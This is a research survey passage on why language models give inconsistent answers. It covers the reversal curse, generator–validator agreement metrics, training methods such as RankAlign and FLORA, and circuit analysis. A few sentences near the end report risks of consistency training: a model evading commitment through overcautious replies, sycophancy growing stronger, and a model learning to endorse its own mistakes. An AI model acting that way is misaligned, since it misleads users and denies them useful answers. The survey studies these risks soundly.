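Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work out the consequences for a very simple model. It has one weight for every pair of tokens, which measures how strongly the first token suggests the second as the next word. Suppose the model reads A and the next token is B. One training step with learning rate η then makes these changes:

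- the weight from A to B rises by η(1 − *p*(B))
- the weight from A to any other token C falls by η*p*(C)
- the weights from B don't change

Here *p* is the probability the model gave each token before the step. The weights from B don't change because B was not in the input, so they didn't affect the prediction.

A toy model has only four tokens: "Uriah", "Daphne", "composer" and "director". All its weights start at zero, so it gives each token a probability of 25%. It then trains once on the two-word text "Uriah composer", with a learning rate of 1.

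| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from "Uriah" to "composer" | 0 | +0.75 |
| Weight from "Uriah" to each other token | 0 | −0.25 |
| Weight from "composer" to "Uriah" | 0 | 0 |
| Weight from "composer" to each other token | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of "composer" after "Uriah" | 25% | 48% |
| Probability of "Uriah" after "composer" | 25% | 25% |

A second step raises the forward probability to 65%, and with enough steps it approaches 100%. The reverse probability stays at 25%. In a longer text, training would also change the weights from "composer", but only to predict whatever follows it, such as "of". That would make "Uriah" slightly less likely after "composer".

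*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) had already proved similar results for simplified models. It also shows that the failure can persist in a model that starts with some ability to reverse facts, because that ability doesn't extend to new facts.

Real models have many layers, and most of their weights serve many facts at once, so a training step on "A is B" could in principle also change how the model processes B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the step may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A without doing the reverse. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but the step only improves the prediction the model has just made, which was of B given A.

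### Word order or word meaning?

According to the calculation, word order causes the failure. Another possible explanation is that models haven't learned inverse relations. A model trained on "Adam is the father of Ben" might not infer that Ben is Adam's child.

Most reversed questions change both the order and the relation, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Zhu and colleagues separated the two in January 2026 by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented people. For some of these people, the training text gave each relationship in one direction only. The table shows four questions that can follow "Adam is the father of Ben".

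| | Same order as in training | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| **Same relation** | Adam is the father of who? (Ben) | Who is the father of Ben? (Adam) |
| **Inverse relation** | Who is the son of Adam? (Ben) | Ben is the son of who? (Adam) |

The models should do badly on the bottom row if their difficulty is with inverse relations, and in the right-hand column if it is with order.

The results suggest that the models fail because the order of the names changes. With suitable training, they correctly answered over 95% of questions like "Who is the son of Adam?", which keep the names in the text's order, although the text had never called Ben anyone's son. On questions like "Who is the father of Ben?", which reverse that order, they got at most about 50% right, although the text had stated the answer.

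Reversing a friendship doesn't require the model to learn a second word like "son", because if Adam is a friend of Ben, then Ben is a friend of Adam. Yet accuracy fell about as much in the reverse order for friends as for fathers and sons.

The peak of 50% is well above the near-zero scores in the GPT-3 experiment. One possible reason is that each training paragraph described several connected people in shuffled sentences, so Adam's name sometimes came after Ben's. The study used only a few sentence templates and relations, mostly with one training run per setting, and it didn't test reversed questions on a model with ordinary pretraining. It rules out misunderstood relations as the cause in these small models. For larger models, the best evidence against that explanation is that they can answer the reversed question when the fact is in the context.

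### One person in two roles

Order alone doesn't explain why models fail to learn a general rule. Their training text contains many facts in both orders, which should be enough to teach them that if Mary is John's wife, John is Mary's husband. Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that models can't apply such a rule because they don't connect an entity they read about with the same entity when they have to name it.

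In the sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", the model reads the subject, Tom, and predicts the object, Mary. Wang and Sun suggest that the early layers build a representation of a person the model reads about, while the late layers build one of a person it is about to name. If the two representations of Mary are unconnected, what the model learns about her when predicting her name won't help when her name appears in a question.

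To test this, they first removed names altogether. They represented each person as a single unit with its own adjustable list of numbers, and the model had to pick the right person from the full set. They trained an ordinary GPT-2-style model in the ordinary way, on many facts in both directions and on others in one direction only. It learned to reverse the one-way facts, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81–0.98, depending on its size and the amount of data. This measure gives 1 when the model ranks the right answer first, ½ when it ranks it second, ⅓ when it ranks it third, and so on.

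Wang and Sun then gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname. Every version of the model they tried had 0.0% accuracy on reversed questions. The facts and the rule were unchanged, so the names must have caused the difficulty.

They then had the model predict its own internal representation of the next person instead of the tokens in that person's name. This forces the model to represent a person the same way when predicting them as an answer as when reading their name. The change restored much of the ability to reverse facts, but performance fell in deeper models and when more people shared a first name or surname.

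Wang and Sun attribute this remaining problem to interference between similar names. Suppose two people have internal representations **a** and **b**, and their names activate patterns **α** and **β** in the layer below. If **g**ₐ and **g**_b are the changes that training calls for, the actual change to **a** is proportional to:

|**α**|² **g**ₐ + (**α** · **β**) **g**_b

The second term is zero only if the two patterns don't overlap. Otherwise, learning about Mary Stone also shifts the model's representation of Mary Smith. A memory layer that gives each name its own entry reduced this interference and greatly improved the results. The layer didn't help without the change in what the model predicts.

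These designs are far from a general solution. The researchers had to know where in the network each person's representation would be. The memory layer is also designed for people with exactly one name, so it would treat "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" as two people.

The binding account mostly complements the order account. Next-token training on "A is B" does not directly strengthen the path from B to A. The experiment without names shows that the model can still learn that path indirectly if it represents B the same way in both roles. However, nobody has shown that mismatched representations cause the failures of large commercial models.

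### Training that predicts the missing name

If the model fails because it never has to predict A from B, the simplest fix is to include each fact in the training data in both orders. Zhu and colleagues did this for people's jobs ("A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A"), and accuracy became nearly identical in the two directions.

Training a model on both orders of a fact helps it reverse that fact, but not others. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained a model from scratch on 39,800 short statements. All but 200 had a reversed counterpart in the training data. After ordinary next-token training, the model scored near 0% when tested on the reverse of those 200. Training GPT-3 on other facts in both orders had not helped it either.

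Another approach hides part of the text. In masked language modelling, the model sees a sentence with gaps, such as "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fills them in using the words on both sides. Masked fine-tuning adapts this to models that read from left to right. The model reads the sentence with a gap, then trains on predicting the complete sentence. Because it reads the film's title before it has to predict "Daphne Barrington", training helps it recall the name from the title.

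The table shows accuracy on reversed questions. The last column gives results for the same methods when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

| | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |

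The last column is strong evidence for the order account, because seeing words on both sides didn't help unless the model also had to predict the right one. The first two columns don't show which method is better, because the tests on celebrities and nonsense words used different models. Masked language modelling used BERT-Large, which has 340 million parameters, while masked fine-tuning used a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found signs that a model trained to answer in both directions stores the two directions as separate entries.

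### Diffusion models

Masked diffusion models are language models trained to fill gaps in text. To write, they start with a text made up entirely of gaps and fill it in over several steps. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA and Dream, on facts stated in one order, and did the same with three models that write from left to right.

| | Reversed, after training on parent → child | Reversed, after training on child → parent | General facts, trained order | General facts, reversed |
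|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 48.3% | 43.7% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 6.9% | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 3.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The diffusion models did much better, though they still missed many facts they could recall in the trained order. Dream's developers converted it from a left-to-right model, which may be why its results are less even.

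Hiding words doesn't fully explain the advantage. Training on "____ is B" teaches the model to find A when B comes after the gap. In the reversed question, "B is ____", B comes before the gap. Jeon and colleagues show why the lesson can carry over in a model with one layer. The support that B gives to A is the product of two numbers:

(attention that the gap pays to B) × (stored weight from B to A)

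In most modern models, a token's position affects how much the model attends to it when filling a gap, but not how much the token then raises the probability of a particular answer. Training the model to fill in A in "____ is B" increases how much B raises the probability of A. This also helps the model fill in A in "B is ____", provided that it still attends to B when B comes before the gap.

They tested this by changing only how a one-layer model represents position. With an older method that makes the stored evidence depend on position too, the model answered 11.5% of reversed questions correctly. With RoPE, the method used in LLaDA and Dream, it scored 43.1%. With ALiBi, which adds a simple distance adjustment to the attention scores, it scored 99.8%. All three versions scored over 98% in the trained order. A one-layer left-to-right model scored 99.8% in the trained order and 0% in reverse.

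### The identity bridge

All these fixes either show the model the reversed fact or change how it trains. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds statements to the training data that carry no new information, such as "The name of Bob is Bob".

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 100 invented married couples. For each couple, the training data contained three kinds of question and answer:

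- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob. (repeated six times)
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

During training, the model never had to produce "Alice" from "Bob". Yet it correctly answered about 50% of questions like "The wife of Bob is?", compared with about 0% when it trained only on who each woman's husband was. Results for parents and children were similar.

In a simplified one-layer model, ordinary training leaves the weights from each husband to all the wives equal, so the model can't identify his wife. The extra statements make the model link each person to themselves. Training also tends to favour weights with a simple overall pattern, and the simplest pattern that fits both the marriages and the self-links also connects each husband to his own wife. The proof assumes that the model represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which real models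 can only approximate.

The method is fragile. When the researchers replaced the second statement with the plainer "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the marriages. In about 60% of cases, it learned to repeat the name in the question, answering, for example, that Bob's wife was Bob. Success also depended on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. Accuracy on reversed questions was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The main experiments used the setting that scored best on these questions, so the 50% is probably optimistic.

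The length of the names mattered even more. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each "name" was a one-token number, about 50% for two-token names and about 10% for three-token names. This fits Wang and Sun's finding that their model could reverse facts when each person was represented by a single unit, but not when names had several tokens.

### Facts that don't reverse

A model that reversed every sentence would make new mistakes. "Paris is a city" doesn't make Paris the only answer to "Name a city", and "every square is a rectangle" doesn't make every rectangle a square. Jeon and colleagues point out that "A is B" and "B is A" are only shorthand for a fact and its valid inverse. The inverse of "Alice is Bob's mother" is "Bob is Alice's child", and the inverse of "lions are heavier than wolves" is "wolves are lighter than lions".

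Even a valid inverse may have several right answers. If Bob is one of Alice's three children, a model that names one of the other two when asked for a child of Alice hasn't failed to reverse the fact about Bob. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing facts with descriptions that fit only one person.

This also limits what we can conclude from the fixes. The diffusion results explain how a model can reuse a link from B to A, but not how it learns which statements are still true when reversed. A model that makes such links more easily might also reverse statements that it shouldn't.

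### GPT-5 and Gemini 3

Recent large models have much less trouble with reversed questions about well-documented facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for the part of the fact that comes second in the article, such as where Oasis played their first gig. A reverse question asks for the part that comes first, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

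The researchers considered only facts that the model could complete when it saw the preceding part of the article. Without a chance to reason first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. Rewording the questions made no significant difference, so models were more sensitive to direction than to phrasing.

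The nine-point gap is much smaller than the gap in the GPT-3 experiment, but the two tests measure different things. GPT-3 was trained on each invented fact in only one order. A fact in Wikipedia may also appear on many other pages, in both orders, so GPT-5 may have learned many of the reversed facts directly.

When the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

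Another possible explanation is that when "Oasis" appears among the options, the model uses the forward link from Oasis to the Boardwalk club and checks whether it fits the question. It could then answer correctly without any link from the club to the band. The multiple-choice result shows that the model can use the fact when it sees both halves, which the forward link alone would allow.

Reasoning before answering nearly closed the gap in free text too. It raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which left a difference of two points. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning helps the model find facts it has already stored. It might do this by leading the model to list candidates. Once the model has written "Oasis" in a list of Manchester bands, it can use the forward link from that name to the fact in the question. The study doesn't test this.

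Reasoning might also have helped the left-to-right models that Jeon and colleagues tested, including the reasoning model Qwen 3.5, but the study's limit of 32 tokens per reply left almost no room for it. None of these studies taught a frontier model a new fact in one order and then let it reason at length about the reverse, so it is unclear how well reasoning works when the training text states the fact in only one order.

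## When is a mismatch a real contradiction, and can training remove it?

In the reversal experiments, each question had only one right answer, so giving it a near-zero probability was a clear failure. Many questions have several right answers, and a model may give one of them a very low probability just because people rarely say it. A model asked to name a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart is much more likely to write "heart attack" than "myocardial infarction", and one asked for a noble gas is much more likely to write "helium" than "oganesson", an artificial element that few texts mention. A model that rarely writes the less common answers but accepts all four when a validator query proposes them has not contradicted itself.

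### Comparing scores over many answers

Li and colleagues tested models on answers the models had written themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues consider this too narrow, because developers also use models to judge text from other sources, including answers the judging model would be unlikely to write. Testing a model only on its own answers would also miss the "multi-verse" state that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which the model still accepts an old answer that it no longer writes.

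In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. For every candidate answer, right or wrong, they compute two scores:

- **Generator score:** log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the answer's first token comes next after the generator query.
- **Validator score:** log(P(yes) / P(no)) after the validator query.

Both scores are log-odds, so 0 means even odds and a positive number means more likely than not. The test is the correlation between the two scores over all questions and candidates. It is 1 if the validator score rises linearly with the generator score, and 0 if the two have no linear relationship.

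For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about whether one thing is a kind of another. Part of that correlation reflects only accuracy, because a model that is good at both tasks scores right answers high on both and wrong answers low on both. The correlation was 0.55 among right answers alone and 0.45 among wrong answers. On trivia questions, for which the researchers had only right answers, it was 0.19.

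Only some of the mismatches in this test are contradictions. Gemma's most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit, which is a contradiction. Gemma also agreed that poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". These answers may not conflict, since "dog" is a more natural way to finish the sentence. Both cases count against the model in the correlation.

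### Correcting for how common an answer is

In July 2026, three of the RankAlign researchers and a new co-author derived a correction in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*. They start from an ideal agent that is unsure which answers to a question are right. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible answer keys, which mark every possible answer as right or wrong. To answer the question, it draws one key at random and picks an answer that the key marks as right. If asked for a wrong answer, it draws a key and picks one marked as wrong.

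For any one answer, such as "helium", let:

- *V* be the total probability of the keys that mark it as right. This is how strongly the agent believes the answer.
- *G* be the probability that the agent gives this answer when someone asks for a right one.
- *W* be the probability that it gives this answer when someone asks for a wrong one.

To give "helium" as a right answer, the agent must draw a key that marks helium as right and then pick helium from everything else on that key's list of right answers. Let *s* be the average probability of that pick. Let *s*′ be the average probability of picking helium as a wrong answer from a key that marks it as wrong. Then:

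*G* = *V* × *s*

*W* = (1 − *V*) × *s*′

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives the result:

*V* / (1 − *V*) = (*G* / *W*) × *r*, where *r* = *s*′ / *s*

The left side is the odds that the answer is right, which a validator query should measure. The right side depends on what the agent says when it has to produce an answer. Dividing by *W* removes the effect of how common the answer is, because a common word is likely to come up whether it is right or wrong.

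The next table applies this to two noble gases, using invented numbers and assuming that *r* is 1.

| | Helium | Oganesson |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a right answer (*G*) | 0.49 | 0.00049 |
| Probability as a wrong answer (*W*) | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| *G* / *W* | 49 | 49 |
| Belief that the answer is right (*V*) | 98% | 98% |

The agent is 1,000 times as likely to say "helium" as "oganesson", but it is equally sure of both. RankAlign's raw scores would make this agent look inconsistent.

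The derivation assumes that every answer is either right or wrong and that the agent is never completely certain which. It also assumes that the agent follows its chosen key and uses the same beliefs for all three kinds of request. The researchers acknowledge that language models are not agents of this kind and have no consistent set of beliefs about the answers.

Without an assumption about *r*, the formula rules out very little, because some value of *r* can account for almost any difference between the two sides. The only limits are that *G* can't exceed *V* and *W* can't exceed 1 − *V*, since *s* and *s*′ are probabilities. So an agent that says "helium" 90% of the time but is only 50% sure of it is inconsistent, whatever the value of *r*.

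The researchers set *r* to 1 because they can't measure it. This assumes that the agent would pick a given answer equally often from a list of right answers and from a list of wrong ones. In the example, an agent that drew a key marking helium as wrong would have to name helium half the time, even though it could choose from everything in the world that isn't a noble gas. If it named helium only 1% of the time, *W* would be 0.0002 and *G* / *W* would be 2,450, although the agent's actual odds would still be 49.

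An error like this is harmless if it is the same for every answer to a question, because it adds the same amount to every log-odds score and leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. It matters when *r* differs between answers. Suppose the agent is ten times as likely to pick oganesson from a list of wrong answers as from a list of right ones, perhaps because obscure elements make good decoys. *W* then rises to 0.0001 and *G* / *W* falls to 4.9. Someone who assumed *r* is 1 would conclude that the agent is much less sure of oganesson than of helium, and would see a contradiction even though the agent is consistent.

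To apply the formula to a language model, the researchers ask it for a right answer, a wrong answer and a yes/no verdict. The corrected generator score is log *G* − log *W*. The request for a wrong answer is the least reliable of the three, since developers rarely train models to give wrong answers on purpose. So the researchers also tried a simpler correction, which replaces *W* with the probability of the same text when the prompt contains no question.

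They tried both corrections on existing models before any further training. The table shows the correlation between generator and validator scores for Gemma 4 31B on the Python problems and Gemma 2 9B on the other two tasks.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected with no-question probability | Corrected with wrong-answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
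| Solving Python problems | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Naming members of a category | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The correlation rose in five of the six comparisons, so some of the apparent inconsistency came from how common the answers were. In one instruction task, for example, the model had to rewrite a sentence as an email with at least ten placeholders, and the uncorrected score favoured a short, generic email with too few. However, the correction that follows from the theorem did much worse on instructions than the one that needs less computation, which suggests that asking a model for wrong answers is a poor way to estimate *W* for long texts.

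### Training on answers that agree

Researchers have also tried to remove inconsistency by training. The first method, consistency fine-tuning, comes from Li and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. The model answers generator queries, then answers validator queries about what it wrote.
2. A program discards every pair of replies that disagree.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the remaining pairs, so that it becomes more likely to give both the answer and the matching verdict.
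4. The fine-tuned model produces a new set of pairs, and the cycle repeats.

Nobody has to supply the correct answers for this training. Li and colleagues ran three rounds of it with Alpaca-30B on the six tasks of their original test. The abstract of the published version reports that consistency rose from 60% to 93%, but the 60% comes from prompts that asked for an immediate answer. When the model wrote out its reasoning on the two arithmetic tasks, consistency was already 65.1% before training, and it reached 85.9%, 93.0% and 94.1% after the three rounds.

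The filter in step 2 is essential. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all its replies, including those that disagreed, its average consistency fell slightly, to 63.4%.

### Training scores to agree

RankAlign trains a model on pairs of candidate answers. If the model is clearly more likely to write answer *a* than answer *b*, training makes it more likely to reply "yes" to *a* than to *b*. The quantity that training reduces is:

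loss = −log σ(log P(yes to *a*) − log P(yes to *b*))

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as "yes" to *a* becomes more likely relative to "yes" to *b*.

On four tasks with small Gemma and Llama models, RankAlign raised the correlation by an average of about 0.32. On the category questions, it rose from 0.76 to 0.94 for Gemma 2 2B. But the loss depends only on the ratio of the two "yes" probabilities. It is the same whether they are 80% and 40% or 2% and 1%, so training can lower both without increasing the loss. The next table shows the results on trivia questions when the proposed answer was always right.

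| | Correlation | Replies "yes" to right answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 3B**, untrained | 0.13 | 100% |
| After consistency fine-tuning | 0.38 | 100% |
| After RankAlign | 0.70 | 5% |
| **Llama 3.2 3B Instruct**, untrained | 0.19 | 64% |
| After consistency fine-tuning | 0.40 | 100% |
| After RankAlign | 0.65 | 0% |

After RankAlign, the Instruct model rejected every right answer, although its correlation had more than tripled. It would contradict itself whenever it wrote a right answer and then checked it. A program could still use the order of the model's validator scores by setting a different cut-off between "yes" and "no", but this would not help a user who reads only the reply. For consistency fine-tuning, the last column doesn't show whether the model can reject wrong answers. The test contained none, so a model that says "yes" to everything would also score 100%.

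RankAlign also treats a rarely used answer as a doubtful one. It can compare answers to different questions, so it could train Gemma to be more likely to confirm that olives are fruit than that poodles are mammals, just because Gemma writes "mammal" less often than "fruit".

FLORA, the training method in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, avoids this by comparing only answers to the same question and by using the corrected generator score. Unlike RankAlign, which adjusts the validator to match the generator, FLORA adjusts the generator to match the validator, on tasks where the validator is more accurate. It also trains the model on some answers labelled right or wrong, and drops any pair in which the validator's preference conflicts with a label.

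The next table shows correlations for Qwen 3.5 9B, using whichever of the two corrections suited each task better. "Ordinary fine-tuning" uses only the labelled answers.

| | Instructions | Python | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| RankAlign | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FLORA, no-question correction | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
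| FLORA, wrong-answer correction | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

FLORA clearly beat RankAlign only on instructions. Its best result was with Gemma 4 31B on Python problems, where it raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.76, compared with 0.49 for the next best method.

### Training on several question formats

These methods concern producing and checking answers. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model's answers agree across question formats. They took 11,842 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and had language models rewrite each as a true/false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. Three wordings in each of the four formats gave 142,104 versions. They then fine-tuned models on some of the questions, with the correct answers, and tested them on others.

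A model passes a format if it answers at least two of the three wordings correctly. The table shows results for GLM4-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. The second row is a control in which the model trained only on multiple-choice versions. For the third row, training mixed formats for 30% of the questions and used the same amount of data as the control.

| | Passes multiple choice | Passes open question | Passes all four formats |
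|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Four formats for a random 30% of questions | 51.6% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| Four formats for every question | 52.7% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

Extra multiple-choice practice improved only the multiple-choice score, so the other gains must have come from the variety of formats. The test questions were new to the model, so it can't have memorized their answers during fine-tuning.

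Liu and colleagues measure consistency by dividing the share of questions passed in all four formats by the share passed in at least one. Training raised this ratio from 16% to 21%, but guessing distorts it. A model that guesses each reply independently has a 50% chance of getting at least two of three true/false wordings right, so many questions count as passed in one format through luck. Open questions are much harder to pass by guessing. Of the questions that GLM4-9B passed in open form, it passed 45% in all four formats before training and 57% afterwards. By this measure, the model was more consistent before training than the first ratio suggests, and training still helped.

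Model size also helped. GLM4-32B passed 26.0% of questions in all four formats without this training and 31.1% with it, so even the trained model failed at least one format on more than two thirds of the questions.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

A model that has learned to be consistent in general should also contradict itself less on tasks it was not trained on, but the evidence for this is mixed.

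Li and colleagues tested consistency fine-tuning on new examples of the same kinds of task. After Alpaca-30B was trained on one set of trivia questions, its consistency on a different set rose from 71% to 86%. Consistency also rose from 66% to 87% on writing styles absent from the fine-tuning data, such as "insightful", and from 75% to 90% on new categories of harmful questions. These results don't show that fine-tuning on trivia makes a model more consistent at arithmetic.

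Rodriguez and colleagues tested transfer between tasks. They trained two models with RankAlign on each of four tasks and measured the change in correlation on the other three, which gave 24 comparisons. The correlation rose in 13 of them. Training on categories or synonyms raised it in 11 of 12 cases, while training on trivia or on predicting the last word of a passage raised it in only two of 12. Within the category task, the gains held up well when the test used entirely different words.

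The tests of FLORA used new prompts or new categories within the same three tasks. Liu and colleagues tried a separate benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, but it doesn't contain the same question in several formats, so it can't measure consistency. Accuracy there rose by 0.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 1.2 on open questions and 0.1 on true/false questions. The largest model trained in any of these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and none of the results show how well the methods would work on the strongest current models.

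### Does accuracy rise too?

Replies that agree with each other are more likely to be right, so training on them can raise accuracy without an outside source of correct answers. When Li and colleagues filtered Alpaca-30B's arithmetic answers to keep those that agreed, the share that were right rose from 66% to 83%. On trivia, the filter hardly improved the answers, and training on them hardly changed the model's ability to produce right ones.

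The next table averages the scores for the six tasks. GPT-4 graded the written replies in three of them.

| | Consistency | Accuracy when producing | Accuracy when checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| After round 1 | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| After round 2 | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| After round 3 | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first round. By the third, consistency was still rising while accuracy at producing answers was falling. Much of the decline came from planning arithmetic, where consistency rose from 82% to 97% between the first and third rounds but the share of problems the model solved fell from 63% to 48%. One possible explanation is that the generator query requires changing exactly one number, while the validator query covers only whether the sum is correct, so a solution that changes two numbers can pass the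 check and still be wrong.

A weaker model benefits less, because more of the replies that pass the filter are wrong. Alpaca-7B's consistency on the style task rose from 61% to 82%, but the quality of its writing fell from 61% to 60%. Li and colleagues suggest that the smaller model was not accurate enough initially for its consistent replies to be useful training data.

RankAlign often left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. For Gemma 2 2B on trivia, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer fell from 0.53 to 0.10, so the model became much worse at producing it. A version that also penalized the model for drifting from its original behaviour kept the rank score at 0.45 and had a higher correlation, but the penalty didn't help consistently on other tasks.

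FLORA generally made models better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For Gemma 4 31B on Python problems, the probability that a random right solution scored higher than a random wrong one rose from 0.73 to 0.94. But agreement may not explain all of the improvement, because FLORA also trains on labelled answers. With Qwen 3.5 9B, ordinary fine-tuning on labels alone raised the same measure from 0.66 to 0.94, while FLORA reached 0.89 at best. The version of FLORA based on the theorem also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score for ranking replies to instructions from 0.78 to 0.61. The researchers scored only answers that they supplied, so they haven't shown that FLORA improves the answers a model writes itself.

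Multi-format training has the clearest benefit for users, since accuracy rose in all four formats. But unlike consistency fine-tuning, it requires knowing the correct answers to the training questions.

### Agreement without a single store

Agreement after training doesn't establish that a model now reads both answers from one stored fact. Consistency fine-tuning adds together two separate goals, making the chosen answer more likely after the generator query and making the matching verdict more likely after the validator query. Suppose a model kept one table of facts for writing and another for checking. Training could correct entries in each table until the two matched, and the model would then pass a consistency test with both tables still in place.

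Better agreement on new questions is harder to explain by matching individual entries, but it doesn't require a shared store of facts. A model could instead learn a general rule, such as accepting any answer it would be likely to write. RankAlign trains almost exactly this rule, which applies to wrong answers as much as to right ones.

A model can therefore learn to endorse its own mistakes. When Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on trivia, about 18% of the answers the model accepted were wrong. Fine-tuning it on all the accepted answers would make it more likely to repeat those errors and to approve them.

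Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency much more widely, but they warn that a model could meet this goal in useless ways, such as by replying so cautiously that it never says anything it might later contradict. They recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its original behaviour. They also cite Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can strengthen sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in models built to study such flaws.

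A more direct test for a shared store would be to train a model to be consistent, then teach it a new fact through generator queries alone. If it could immediately verify the fact and reject close alternatives, that would be evidence that it uses the same information for both kinds of query. If it had to learn the verdicts separately, its earlier consistency would look more like the result of training two separate sets of answers to match.

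## Do different questions about one fact use different parts of the model?

Comparing a model's answers doesn't show whether they came from the same stored fact, because answers worked out separately can agree and answers drawn from one fact can conflict. Researchers have therefore looked inside models to see which components each question depends on. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this for four pairs of tasks: solving a sum and checking it, rating a text and giving a yes/no verdict on it, answering briefly and at length, and recalling a fact in each direction. All four used open models, because the methods need access to a model's internal numbers, and none of the models had more than 27 billion parameters.

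### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The main way to find one is activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model has to judge two solutions to a problem about apples:

- "5 + 8 = 13. So Jane has 16 apples."
- "5 + 8 = 13. So Jane has 13 apples."

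Patching takes three runs:

1. The model reads the solution with the error and replies "invalid". The researchers save the output of one component, such as an attention head.
2. The model reads the correct solution and replies "valid".
3. The model reads the correct solution again, but the researchers replace that component's output with the one they saved.

If the third reply moves towards "invalid", the component carries information that affects the verdict.

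Testing every connection this way would take too long. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had about 1.46 million candidate connections to consider for a single task in one model. They and others use a shortcut:

estimated effect = (saved output − current output) × sensitivity

The sensitivity is how much a small change in that output would change the reply, and one calculation gives it for every connection. The shortcut assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in the output, so it can be wrong when the two outputs are very different.

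The researchers then rank the connections and keep enough of the strongest for the circuit alone to reproduce the model's behaviour. In the apples example, they would compare how strongly the circuit and the whole model favour "invalid" over "valid". If the two preferences are equally strong, the circuit's faithfulness is 100%.

Ablation means switching off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. The results can be misleading. The model may seem unharmed because another component does the same job, or it may fail at everything because later layers receive values unlike any they received in training. Careful researchers therefore also switch off an equal number of random components for comparison.

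The overlap between two circuits can look large or small depending on how it is measured. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a circuit of 245 connections and another of 53 in one small model, with 49 connections in common. Those 49 are 92% of the smaller circuit but only 20% of the two circuits combined.

### Solving a sum and checking it

Bertolazzi and colleagues gave four small models word problems like the one about Jane, each with a worked solution, and had them complete the sentence "The above reasoning is". An error could appear in the sum, in the final answer, or in both places with the same wrong number.

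| | Error in the sum only | Error in the final answer only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

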